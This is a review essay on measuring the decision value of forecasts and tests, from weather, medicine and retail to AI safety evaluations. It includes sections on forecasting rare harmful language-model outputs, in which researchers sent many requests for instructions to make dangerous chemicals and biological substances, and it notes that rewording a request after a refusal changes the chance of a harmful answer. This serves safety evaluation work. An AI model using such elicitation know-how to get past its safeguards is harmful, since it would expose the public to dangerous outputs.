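*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) calls the extra expense compared with a perfect test "regret" and traces the result to work from 1966. The main text omits the factor of two that the appendix includes, but this does not affect how the score ranks tests. Palmer and Richardson cite work by Murphy, also from 1966, on forecast value averaged over all cost-loss ratios.

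An average can improve while some of the people in it do worse. Suppose evaluators report each result of tests A and B as the correct probability of harm, which is 57% or 4.5% for test A and 26% or 0.8% for test B. The Brier score is then 0.064 for test A and 0.075 for test B. Lower is better, so replacing test B with test A improves the score, but it leaves the regulator much worse off. The score averages over decision-makers, half of whom have a filter that costs more than half the loss it prevents, whereas the regulator's filter costs only 5% of that loss.

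Log loss, another proper scoring rule, gives more weight to very low and very high ratios. Flores and colleagues think this may be desirable when one kind of error is far worse than the other. Any such weighting favours some decision-makers over others. Test C, which has a Brier score of 0.036, avoids this problem because it is sufficient, so it does at least as well at every ratio and therefore on every weighted average.

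### What machine learning researchers report

Many researchers do not use scores of this kind. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and record which measures they used for binary classifiers, which sort cases into two groups. The conferences were ICML (machine learning in general), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). In the table, AUC-ROC measures how often a classifier ranks a positive case above a negative one, and AUC-PR summarises the trade-off between catching positive cases and raising false alarms.

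| Share of relevant papers reporting | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUC-ROC | not stated | not stated | 78.8% |
| AUC-PR | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. Flores and colleagues conclude that researchers often use measures that do not match the decisions their classifiers are for. Using accuracy amounts to assuming that every decision-maker has a cost-loss ratio of 0.5. AUC-ROC suits cases where a fixed budget limits how many people can be treated, as with intensive care beds, but the size of the budget varies. For other decisions, the weight AUC-ROC gives each cost-loss ratio oddly depends on the spread of the classifier's own scores, as the statistician David Hand pointed out in 2009.

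The counts for accuracy and AUC are probably sound. The researchers confirmed the overall pattern with a stronger model and checked a handful of papers themselves. The low count for proper scoring rules is less certain. Haiku was instructed to look for Brier scores, but the list of names it could use in its summary omitted them, though it included mean squared error and cross-entropy. The claim of a mismatch also depends on what decision each classifier was for. The stronger model classified nearly all the decisions as independent of one another, but the researchers left this result out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning.

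### Limiting the average to plausible thresholds

Medical statisticians had already criticised the Brier score for averaging over too many people. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued in 2017 that it gives weight to cost-loss ratios no clinician would consider. They preferred net benefit, the medical measure of value, calculated at a threshold doctors might use.

Flores and colleagues accept the criticism of the ordinary Brier score but not the conclusion that scoring rules are unsuitable. Their answer is to average only over a plausible range of ratios, from lo to hi. They first "clip" each probability, so that anything below lo becomes lo and anything above hi becomes hi. With y as 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one, the score is

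clipped Brier score = [mean of (y − clip(p))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (hi − lo)

Clipping makes sense because anyone whose ratio lies between 2% and 10% should take the same action at a 57% chance of harm as at a 10% chance. The subtracted term is the score a perfect forecast would get after the same clipping. Over that range, test A scores 0.074 and test B scores 0.042, so the ranking reverses and matches the regulator's.

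To test their answer, Flores and colleagues used a million cases to recreate the simulated diagnostic tests from the 2017 paper. Some of the results are below. Higher is better for net benefit, and lower is better for both Brier scores.

| Simulated test | Ordinary Brier score | Net benefit at a 5% threshold | Brier score clipped to 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
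| Well calibrated | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Treat everybody | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The ordinary Brier score ranks the highly specific test first, although that test is worth much less than the highly sensitive one at a 5% threshold. It also ranks treating nobody far above treating everybody. The clipped score corrects both rankings, but it still puts treating everybody below the highly specific test, because it averages over its whole range of thresholds and treating everybody has no net benefit at 20%. That order is wrong for a doctor with a 5% threshold. A doctor who knows the right threshold should therefore use net benefit at that threshold, and the clipped score is for people who know the threshold only roughly.

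The choice of threshold range can change which model looks best. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before they offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, with suggested thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues trained one model to work well around 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was 0.0415, much worse than the three alternatives' 0.0263, but it had the best score of the four within the disputed range.

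The clipped score is proper but not strictly proper, so forecasters whose beliefs fall outside the range lose nothing by misstating them, as long as they stay on the same side of it. With a range of 2% to 10%, someone who believed the chance of harm was 40% could report 11% without penalty. The average also has a clear meaning only if everyone faces the same loss from a miss and differs in the cost of the precaution. In the AI example, the filter costs the same for everyone, but the developer and the regulator count different losses. Averaging their regrets would treat those losses as equal, so it would be better to report the two values separately.

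### When better information discourages further checking

Sufficiency guarantees what a decision-maker could achieve with a test if they know how to use it. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models people who learn from experience whether to rely on a forecast. They get less value from it than the standard formula predicts, and the gap is widest for people with intermediate cost-loss ratios and forecasts of intermediate skill.

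A perfectly rational reader can also make a worse final decision after receiving better information. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies people who receive free advice from an AI system and can then pay for further checks before acting. The paper measures only the quality of the final action and leaves out the cost of the checks, because other people often see only the action.

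In one of their examples, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. There is a 10% chance that the patient is severely ill and treatment is worth 3 units, a 30% chance that the patient has a low-risk condition and treatment is worth 1, and a 60% chance that treatment would do 3 units of harm. Without advice, the doctor runs tests that reduce the benefit by 0.24 units, leaving an average of 0.36.

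An AI system then tells the doctor, with perfect accuracy, whether each patient is severely ill. The doctor treats those who are. For the others, treatment is twice as likely to harm as to help, and finding the patients it would help is no longer worth the cost of testing, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them. The average benefit falls by about 17.6%, to 0.30. The doctor is still better off, because the benefit minus the cost of testing has risen from 0.12 to 0.30, but the patients who would have gained a little from treatment are worse off.

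Good's result holds here, since the free information does not hurt the doctor who uses it. Chen and colleagues show that this is always true under the standard cost function in their example, but they also give a case with a different cost function in which advice lowers the doctor's own net benefit. In these models, the cost of a check depends on what the doctor already believes, so advice can raise the cost of later checks.

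The usual guarantee depends on the shape of the curve that shows the payoff from the best action for each belief about the patient. This curve bends upwards because the doctor can choose the best of several actions. Information splits one belief into several that average to it, and on an upward-bending curve the average payoff after the split is at least as high as before. Once the doctor can buy further checks, the relevant curve shows the payoff after those checks, and it can bend downwards where advice would make the doctor stop checking. Chen and colleagues prove that advice can never worsen the final action if this curve bends upwards everywhere, and that some advice will worsen it if the curve does not.

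The paper proves that, given its family of checking costs, the problem cannot arise for any set of actions or payoffs when there are only two possible states, such as harmful and harmless. It can arise with three. The paper also shows that, where harmful advice exists, making advice steadily more informative, in Blackwell's sense, can make decisions worse before it makes them better. Making advice easier to interpret can also worsen the final action.

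This result is theoretical, with no data on how real people behave, and the size of the effect varies greatly between examples. In another example, about sorting cases into four categories, the loss is only about 0.6%. The paper is about AI advice, not evaluation reports, but a release committee could respond in the same way as the doctor. If a new test rules out catastrophic misuse, the committee might cancel an expensive study that would have found lesser but still serious harms. The committee would save money, but the public would suffer those harms. Chen and colleagues recommend that audits of AI advice record the testing and verification people do after receiving it, as well as their final choices.

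## Evidence from weather forecasts and clinical prediction models

Weather services keep their old forecasts and records of the weather that followed. An analyst can therefore take a past season, assume that people acted whenever the forecast probability exceeded their cost-loss ratio, and add up what they would have spent. Medical researchers do much the same with patients' records.

### One detailed forecast or many coarse ones

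The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes one high-resolution forecast and an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 10 of the 50 forecasts in an ensemble show heavy rain, the probability of heavy rain is roughly 20%.

Palmer and Richardson compared the ensemble with the single forecast for rainfall in the summer of 2014. The event to guard against was more than 5 mm of rain in 24 hours, and they assumed that people with the single forecast would act whenever it predicted that much. The ensemble was more valuable at every ratio, and the single forecast had no value for people with high or low ratios.

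Some of this difference comes from the forecasts' format. Forecasters can turn a single forecast into probabilities by looking up how far off such forecasts have been in the past. Palmer and Richardson say that this makes the single forecast more valuable, but that the ensemble is still better several days ahead.

An American study, *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001), shows where a single forecast can compete with an ensemble. It compared an ensemble of 14 coarse forecasts with a single forecast at about twice the resolution, using results from April to June 1999. The two needed similar amounts of computing, so a weather service might have to choose between them. The study divided a standard measurement of the upper air into ten ranges that normally occur equally often, and tested how well the forecasts predicted each range.

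The study first corrected the ensemble's probabilities. For example, if half the forecasts predict an event that has happened in only 40% of such cases, the corrected probability is 40%. These corrections were based on data from February 1999, before the test period. The corrections to the single forecast were based on the test period itself, which gave that forecast a slight advantage.

One day ahead, the single forecast was competitive only for people with cost-loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5. NCEP's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a summary from the US centre behind the study, gives the same range as a loss of two to five times the cost. According to the summary, the ensemble was better for everybody from three days ahead, but the paper makes that claim only beyond four days.

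Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two farmers whose crops are vulnerable to frost. Protection costs the first farmer 5% of the possible loss, so this farmer should protect the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. It costs the second farmer 90% of the possible loss, so this farmer should act only when the chance is above 90%. In the example, frost follows 10% of the forecasts of no frost, so the first farmer has to protect the crop every night. The chance of frost after a forecast of frost is below 90%, so the second farmer never protects the crop. A yes-or-no forecast is therefore useless to both farmers, but each could use a probability.

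Five days ahead, the single forecast's hit rate and false alarm rate were only slightly worse than a pair of rates the ensemble could achieve. The ensemble's main advantage was its 14 levels of warning, from which people could pick the one that suited their ratio. Up to four days ahead, the single forecast's pair of rates was better than any the ensemble could achieve, so the ensemble was not sufficient for the single forecast in Blackwell's sense.

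The ensemble also had slightly negative value for people with very low ratios. Its weakest warning was when one of 14 forecasts predicted the event, a probability of about 7% before correction, which is too coarse for someone who should act at 1%. A decision-maker worried about a catastrophic AI harm could easily be in that position.

### Different summaries of the same forecasts

People rarely look at every forecast in an ensemble. In *Seamless Prediction of High-Impact Weather Events*, Ben Bouallègue (2023) compared several ways of reducing the same ECMWF ensemble to a single warning index. The older extreme forecast index measures how far the forecasts as a whole depart from the usual local weather. The newer crossing-point forecast finds the most extreme event that is more likely than usual. He tested the indices on heavy rain in Europe in the summer of 2021, defined as daily amounts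 exceeded only 5% of the time in the local climate.

With 500 possible warning levels, the two indices had similar value for most people. The older index was better for people with high ratios. For forecasts one and three days ahead, the newer index was better for people whose ratios were close to the 5% base rate. For forecasts six days ahead, the two were nearly equal.

However, nobody could distinguish 500 levels on a map, so Ben Bouallègue repeated the comparison using six levels for the older index, as on ECMWF's charts, and five for the newer one. The older index became much less useful at long range because most of its values six days ahead are below 0.5, where the charts show little detail. With these fewer levels, the newer index could pick out heavy rain seven days ahead as well as the older one could four days ahead.

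Ben Bouallègue was testing an index he had proposed himself, and he acknowledges that adding lower levels to the charts would improve the older index. But the underlying forecasts were identical, so people lost this value only because of what the charts left out.

### How forecasters publish value

Palmer and Richardson wrote in 2014 that ECMWF regularly updated its value curves on its website. The graphs usually have separate curves for each forecast and for different numbers of days ahead. Readers find their own ratio of precaution cost to damage and see which curve is highest there. Ben Bouallègue stretches the lower end of the ratio scale, because precautions against extreme events usually cost much less than the damage, and marks the base rate with a vertical line.

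*GenCast* includes curves showing the value of forecasts for events of different rarity. For a once-in-seven-years heatwave, when preparations cost 5% of the loss, GenCast's forecasts one day ahead had 1.9 times the value of ECMWF's ensemble. For cyclones, when preparations cost 1% of the loss, GenCast's forecasts had 11% more value one day ahead and 106% more five days ahead. The 106% gain would be small in absolute terms if neither forecast was worth much five days ahead, which readers can check on the curves.

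ECMWF also publishes a single headline score, which doubled in 15 years. Palmer and Richardson interpret it as the average value over all ratios and all amounts of rain. They explain that if a perfect forecast would save Europe €100 billion, a rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.2 would increase the actual saving from €10 billion to €20 billion. This calculation assumes that the same amount is at stake at every ratio, but Zhu and colleagues had found little if any information on most people's ratios.

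### Net benefit and decision curves

In 2006, Vickers and colleagues introduced a similar method for medicine, called decision curve analysis. It uses net benefit, for which Piovani, Sokou and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, give this formula:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and t is the lowest probability of disease at which the doctor would treat. The fraction t/(1 − t) sets the penalty for each false positive. In one example, cancer specialists decide whether to give chemotherapy and radiotherapy after surgery. A specialist who would treat at a 5% chance of the cancer spreading accepts 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. One who worries more about side effects and would treat only at a 50% chance accepts just one.

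This threshold is the same as the cost-loss ratio. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) defines it as the loss from treating a healthy person, divided by the sum of that loss and the profit from treating an ill one. In the cost-loss model, an unnecessary precaution wastes C and a necessary one saves L − C. The threshold is therefore C/(C + L − C), which simplifies to C/L, or r.

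The regulator in the earlier AI example had a ratio of 0.05. For every 1,000 models, test A gave 60 true positives and 45 false positives, so its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.045 × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.0576. This equals the benefit of correctly adding filters to 57.6 of every 1,000 models with no false positives.

In the notation of the value formula, net benefit is Hb − F(1 − b)r/(1 − r). Multiplying by 1 − r gives

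net benefit × (1 − r) = Hb(1 − r) − F(1 − b)r

The right-hand side is the average saving from using a test instead of never acting, which costs b on average. Both amounts are shares of L. Multiplying the saving by the regulator's £60 million loss and by 1,000 releases gives the savings in the earlier table of expenses.

| Policy | Net benefit at r = 0.05 | Net benefit × 0.95 | Saving over filtering none, per 1,000 releases (£ million) |
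|---|---|---|---|
| Filter no model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter every model | 0.0526 | 0.05000 | 3,000 |
| Filter what test A flags | 0.0576 | 0.05475 | 3,285 |
| Filter what test B flags | 0.0808 | 0.07675 | 4,605 |

For any one decision-maker, net benefit and V always rank tests in the same order, but a net benefit of zero means a test is no better than treating nobody, while a V of zero means it is no better than the best blanket policy. Filtering every model without a test achieves almost as much net benefit as Test A, so Test A's net benefit alone may make it look more useful than it is.

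A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. It includes lines for treating everybody and treating nobody, and a prediction model is useful only at thresholds where its curve is above both. Rousson and Zumbrunn drew curves for 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, of whom 1,403 died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. A model that used only cholesterol was useful at thresholds between about 15% and 35%. Adding age, sex, body mass index and blood pressure extended the range to about 50%.

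They then turned the better model into a yes/no test, using the cut-off that gave the highest value of H minus F. This was 30.6%, close to the base rate of 30%. The test worked well for people with thresholds near 30.6%, but farther from that value, its net benefit soon fell below that of treating everybody or treating nobody. This teaching example ignored incomplete follow-up, but it shows the same narrow peak as the value curves for tests A and B.

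Unlike AUC-ROC, net benefit also reveals probabilities that are wrong on average. Piovani and colleagues imagine dividing every probability from a model by five. The model ranks patients in the same order, so its AUC-ROC does not change. But a patient with a 20% risk is now given a 4% risk, and a doctor using a 5% treatment threshold would wrongly withhold treatment.

### Machine learning in heart surgery

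Heart surgeons use risk scores to estimate a patient's chance of dying if they operate. For two decades they have relied mainly on regression-based scores such as EuroSCORE II. Many recent studies report that machine learning models have better discrimination, meaning they are better at ranking high-risk patients above low-risk ones. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that the gain is real but modest, and that surgeons still use the established scores.

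The largest study they tabulate covers 227,087 patients in the UK. Its machine learning models had an AUC-ROC of about 0.83, against 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, so they ranked about one more pair of patients correctly in every 100. Their probabilities were no better calibrated than EuroSCORE II's. The models appeared to have some advantage in net benefit on a decision curve, but the researchers thought the clinical impact would be modest.

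Only two of the six tabulated studies measured net benefit:

| Patients and setting | Best AUC-ROC | Checked calibration | Measured net benefit | Tested at outside hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227,087, UK registry | 0.83 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 165,640, 43 French centres | 0.834 | No | Yes | No |
| 8,493, bypass patients with high blood pressure | 0.82 | No | No | No |
| 7,745, three US centres | 0.83 | Yes | No | Yes |
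| 5,443, one centre | 0.87 | No | No | No |
| 671, one centre | 0.843 | No | No | No |

The model with the highest figure, 0.87, used measurements taken during the operation, so it could not help anyone decide whether to operate. In the study of bypass patients, ordinary logistic regression beat all the machine learning models.

Magouliotis and colleagues chose these studies to represent a range of work, so two out of six is not an estimate for the whole field. They also did not survey surgeons. They attribute the lack of change largely to missing evidence about calibration, net benefit and performance at other hospitals, but they list other obstacles too, including models that surgeons cannot explain to patients and systems that require staff to type in many variables. Their review cannot separate these causes. Surgeons may also be right to ignore an improvement of one more correct ranking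 in 100.

### Whether anybody acted

All these weather and medical figures describe potential value. The analysts assume that people know their ratio, receive the forecast in time and follow the best rule, so a value curve would be the same even if nobody had read the forecast. Zhu and colleagues call this kind of study prescriptive, and distinguish it from descriptive studies, which measure what forecasts are worth to people who often use them badly.

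A decision curve has the same limitation. It shows what would have happened if doctors had treated every patient whose predicted risk was above the threshold, but not whether seeing the prediction would have led them to treat those patients. Magouliotis and colleagues found very few studies that had used a machine learning model in a real surgical clinic and measured whether decisions improved.

Past records are better at showing that a forecast has no value than at showing that it has some. If a forecast has no value at a user's cost-loss ratio even when they follow the best decision rule, presenting it more clearly will not help them.

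### Why AI safety evaluations are harder to check

Many AI safety evaluations report how often a model completed a task but do not give the probability of any later event, so they cannot be scored as forecasts.

Even if evaluators did state probabilities, checking them would take a long time. If developers released 50 major models a year and 1% of these led to a serious attack, it would take about 20 years to observe ten attacks. Ten harmful cases are too few to measure a hit rate well, as the earlier range of 31% to 83% shows, and by then the models would be very different from those at the start. The corrections that Zhu and colleagues used depend on both the forecasting system and the climate staying fairly stable. Even in weather forecasting, they considered forecasts of infrequent events harder to calibrate.

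Estimating the base rate is another difficulty. Zhu and colleagues had 15 years of weather records for working out how often each event normally occurs, but there is no comparable record of attacks using AI models. Without a base rate, a decision-maker cannot calculate V or even tell whether always acting would lead to smaller expected losses than never acting.

Precautions can also hide the outcome. A fruit grower who lights heaters can still check whether there was a frost outside the orchard. But if a filter stops an attack, nobody learns that it would have happened. Suppose a regulator requires filters on every model that test B flags, which is 365 in every 1,000. Those models cause no attacks, and the other 635 cause five. An analyst would see an attack rate of 0.5%, a twentieth of the true base rate, and might conclude that all 365 flags were false alarms, even though 95 were correct.

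In medicine, too, treatment can hide what would have happened without it. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by leaving some patients in a trial untreated, but a regulator could hardly leave filters off dangerous models to see what happened. Records of blocked requests would help a little, but no one could tell from them which requests would have led to an attack.

### Checking predictions of a model's behaviour

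Model behaviour is much easier to observe than serious harm, so evaluators could predict behaviour instead. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes testing whether developers can predict the results of evaluations they have not run.

In his main example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator. The regulator writes new tests of the same kind of task, with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer without letting it run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each one. If the predictions are hardly better than chance, the developer probably does not understand how its results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release. To pass, the developer might have to predict better than people who know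 only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

A regulator might want to penalise developers more for underestimating a dangerous capability than for overestimating it. Chan warns that this would encourage developers to exaggerate, and suggests grading their reasoning as well. Asking developers for probabilities could also help, because the regulator could then use the clipped Brier score that Flores and colleagues proposed. This score can be restricted to low thresholds, where missing a danger matters most, and developers still cannot expect to improve their scores by exaggerating.

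Chan is unsure whether the exercise is worthwhile. Developers could run the extra tests without predicting anything, and everyone's predictions might be about equally poor. The method also compares one set of tests with another, so it gives only indirect evidence about real use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI predicted how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, kept the beginning of each one, and had the new model write the next response. They based their predictions on these responses and later checked them against production data.

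The simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time. This figure covers only misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and only cases where the researchers could compare the simulation with a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a correlation can be high even if every prediction is, say, three times too large.

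The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed a lot. It had a smaller error than a baseline from the previous model's production data in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the 9 with small changes. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses the method alongside other tests in its safety review before release. It would be useful to know whether the results have changed any release decision.

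### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Some behaviour is too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Suppose every request of a certain kind has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of producing one, but 100,000 requests from the public have a 63% chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some requests produced harmful answers only after 10,000 or more attempts. Simulating deployment does not solve this because the method loses resolution when events are rare enough, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out.

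Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures from a small test. They estimated each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it will produce the unwanted behaviour. Two requests that both get safe answers in a test may have very different elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

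Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. The researchers found that it grows with n in a fairly regular way:

−ln Q(n) = k × n^(−c)

The constants k and c are positive and are estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. In this invented example, two points are enough to show the method. The third column falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in requests, and the forecaster assumes that this will continue.

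| Requests, n | Q(n) | −ln Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0045% | 10.0 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.034% | 8.0 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.17% | 6.4 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.60% | 5.1 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 computer-generated requests for instructions to make each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Most of their experiments measured a stand-in for real help, such as the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

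Across all settings for predicting the single most dangerous request, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Forecasts that are too low matter more for safety because they could lead a developer to release a model without a safeguard it needs.

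Whether a tenfold error matters depends on the decision. Suppose a developer would add a safeguard if the most dangerous request had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. A forecast of 1 in a million could be ten times too low without affecting the decision, but if the forecast were 1 in 2,000, the same error would lead the developer to leave out a safeguard it would otherwise have added.

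The method also assumes that test requests come from the same mix as the requests the model will receive after release. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who do not adapt, but a real attacker might reword a request after each refusal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that small changes to a request can alter the chance of a harmful answer, so a forecast based on the original wording could be badly wrong.

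## Simulations and experiments on how reports change decisions

In simulations and experiments, researchers can change the forecast, keep everything else the same and compare the decisions. This can show what somebody would have done with a different forecast, which past records seldom reveal.

### More accurate forecasts and shop orders

*Does Improved Forecast Accuracy Translate to Business Value?* (Robette, 2023) simulated a shop's orders to test whether more accurate sales forecasts make money. The forecasts came from the 2020 M5 competition, where teams predicted product sales at Walmart stores. The organisers published about 130 sets of forecasts, including the 50 best single-figure entries, the 50 best probabilistic ones and about 30 simple benchmarks.

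The competition scored only accuracy, so Robette simulated the decisions himself. In his simulation, a shop reviews its stock once a week, uses the forecast to set a target level and orders enough to reach it, with delivery three days later. He took realistic profit margins, pack sizes and service targets from other sources, then added up the gains and costs of each order. The simulation covered more than 32,000 series of sales figures and produced over 9.4 million cases.

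| Effect of using the more accurate forecast | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Same decision, same result | 80% |
| Better financial result | 12.6% |
| Worse financial result | 7.3% |

When the better forecast changed the decision, it made the result worse in slightly more than a third of cases. The pattern was similar for all six error measures that Robette tried.

Pack sizes are one reason a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse order. Suppose a shop has empty shelves, buys a product in packs of 12 and will have 12 customers. If the shop forecasts 9 sales, it is off by 3 but orders one pack, which is exactly what it needs. If it forecasts 13, it is off by only 1 but orders two packs, leaving 12 items unsold.

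The better forecasts were still worth having overall. Robette says they created $8,376 in value and destroyed $3,251. He also says the losses reduced the gain by about 28%, which fits those figures only if the $8,376 is what remained after the losses, but the balance is positive either way.

The percentages depend on the ordering rule and costs he chose, and he does not claim they apply elsewhere. A release committee has fewer options than a shop, so a small improvement in a test may be even less likely to change the committee's decision. However, nobody has run the equivalent simulation for AI releases.

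### Warnings that lose credibility

Robette's shop always follows its ordering rule, but people often ignore warnings. Roulston and Smith added this tendency to the cost-loss model in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*.

The first example is Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. If six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10 to answer the boy, his cry costs the village $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total, so the cost-loss ratio is 0.10. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of one is above 10%, even if as many as 90% of his cries are false alarms. In the fable, however, the villagers stop responding after two or three false alarms.

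Let p be the forecast probability of harm, c the cost-loss ratio and w the probability above which the forecaster issues a warning. The compliance rate, q, is the chance that somebody acts on a warning. Without a warning, the expected expense is p, in units of the loss. With a warning it is qc + (1 − q)p, because those who comply pay for the precaution and the rest remain exposed.

In the simplest version, every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common. The average expense is then

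J = 1/2 + qc(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2

The 1/2 is the average loss if nobody acts, the second term is the spending on precautions, and the third is the loss they prevent. If compliance is the same at every threshold, J is lowest when w = c, which is the usual cost-loss rule.

Roulston and Smith then assume that people comply more when the forecaster warns only of likelier events. The simplest assumption is q = w, so a forecaster who warns at 10% gets 10% compliance and one who warns at 60% gets 60%. Putting this into the formula and setting its slope to zero gives

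(3/2)w² − 2cw + c − 1/2 = 0

w = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] / 3

For a ratio of 0.10, the best threshold rises from 0.10 to about 0.59. As the ratio approaches zero, the best threshold approaches 1/√3, or 58%, the figure Roulston and Smith give. They note that the UK's severe weather service used a similar threshold of 60% for its early warnings.

When q = w and the ratio is 0.10, warning at 10% leaves an average expense of 0.46 of the loss, and warning at 59% reduces it to 0.33. If everybody complied, warning at 10% would reduce it to 0.095, so the higher threshold removes only part of the extra expense caused by disbelief.

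The large shift in the threshold comes from assuming that people are very distrustful, with nine-tenths ignoring a forecaster who warns at 10%. A more general version uses q = w^λ, where a higher λ means less tolerance of false alarms, and allows high probabilities to be rare. For a ratio of 0.01, adjusting the threshold saved the most, over 50%, when high probabilities were common and people were only mildly intolerant of false alarms (λ of about 0.2). The best threshold in that case was about 0.30. When high probabilities were rare and people were very intolerant, the saving was below 5%, because people acted only on near-certain warnings, which were very rare. Warnings of catastrophic AI harm would probably fall under these latter conditions.

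Roulston and Smith had no data on how compliance changes with the warning threshold, and called the relationship poorly understood. Under their remedy, an evaluation team that flagged a model only when harm was more likely than not might keep its credibility, but a regulator with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 would no longer hear about a 30% risk. Reporting the probability itself might avoid this problem, if readers can use it.

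### Probabilities, advice and plain forecasts

*A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues) introduced a game for testing whether people can use probabilities. Each player decides each winter day whether to salt a town's roads. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) used a version of the game to compare ways of presenting a forecast. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes these experiments in detail.

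Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and a freezing night without salt cost $6,000, so players should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Players who did well earned a few real dollars. In the first experiment, 304 psychology students played for 120 simulated days, and LeClerc analysed the results of 284. Everybody saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and others saw advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% rule. The forecasts were off by an average of about 3°F for half the game and about 6.5°F for the other half.

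The table covers the 150 players who had the more accurate forecasts first. It shows how much more their decisions cost per day, on average, than the best possible decisions.

| What players saw | Extra cost with accurate forecasts | Extra cost with less accurate forecasts | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
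| Temperature and percentage chance | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Players who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. Their decisions also worsened less when the forecasts became less accurate. But among the 134 players who received the less accurate forecasts first, the format made no significant difference. LeClerc thinks they lost trust early and never regained it. If release committees react similarly, clearer reports may not help an evaluation team with a poor record.

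The percentages had a drawback at low probabilities. When the chance of freezing was just below 17%, players who saw it as a percentage salted unnecessarily only 10% of the time, compared with 30% for players who saw only a temperature. But when the chance was between 17% and 23%, they wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the temperature-only group. A release committee could make the same mistake by rejecting a cheap safeguard against a severe but unlikely harm.

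Following the advice would have given the best long-run result, but players abandoned it after an average of three days. In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc explained to some players how the advice worked and to others why following it would benefit them in the long run. Neither explanation significantly increased players' trust in the advice or reduced the average cost of their decisions.

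A third experiment, with 178 students, combined the advice with the chance of freezing. The average daily cost was $1,034 for players who saw the chance as a percentage and $1,054 for those who saw it as days out of 100, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only a temperature. LeClerc recommends the combination, but no group saw the chance of freezing without advice, so the experiment cannot show how much the advice contributed.

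In *Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts* (2012), Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues paid University of Exeter students for choosing the more probable of several temperature outcomes. Students given information about uncertainty did better on average. *Communication of uncertainty in temperature forecasts* (2015), which seems to report the same experiment, adds that the information was sometimes harmful.

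### A test of the cry-wolf effect

LeClerc also tested Roulston and Smith's proposal directly. He recruited 388 students for a 60-day version of the game and analysed results from 354. The penalty for a freezing night was now $5,000, so the correct threshold was 20%. Different groups received advice to salt at different thresholds, and some players also saw the chance of freezing. The roads froze on 18 nights.

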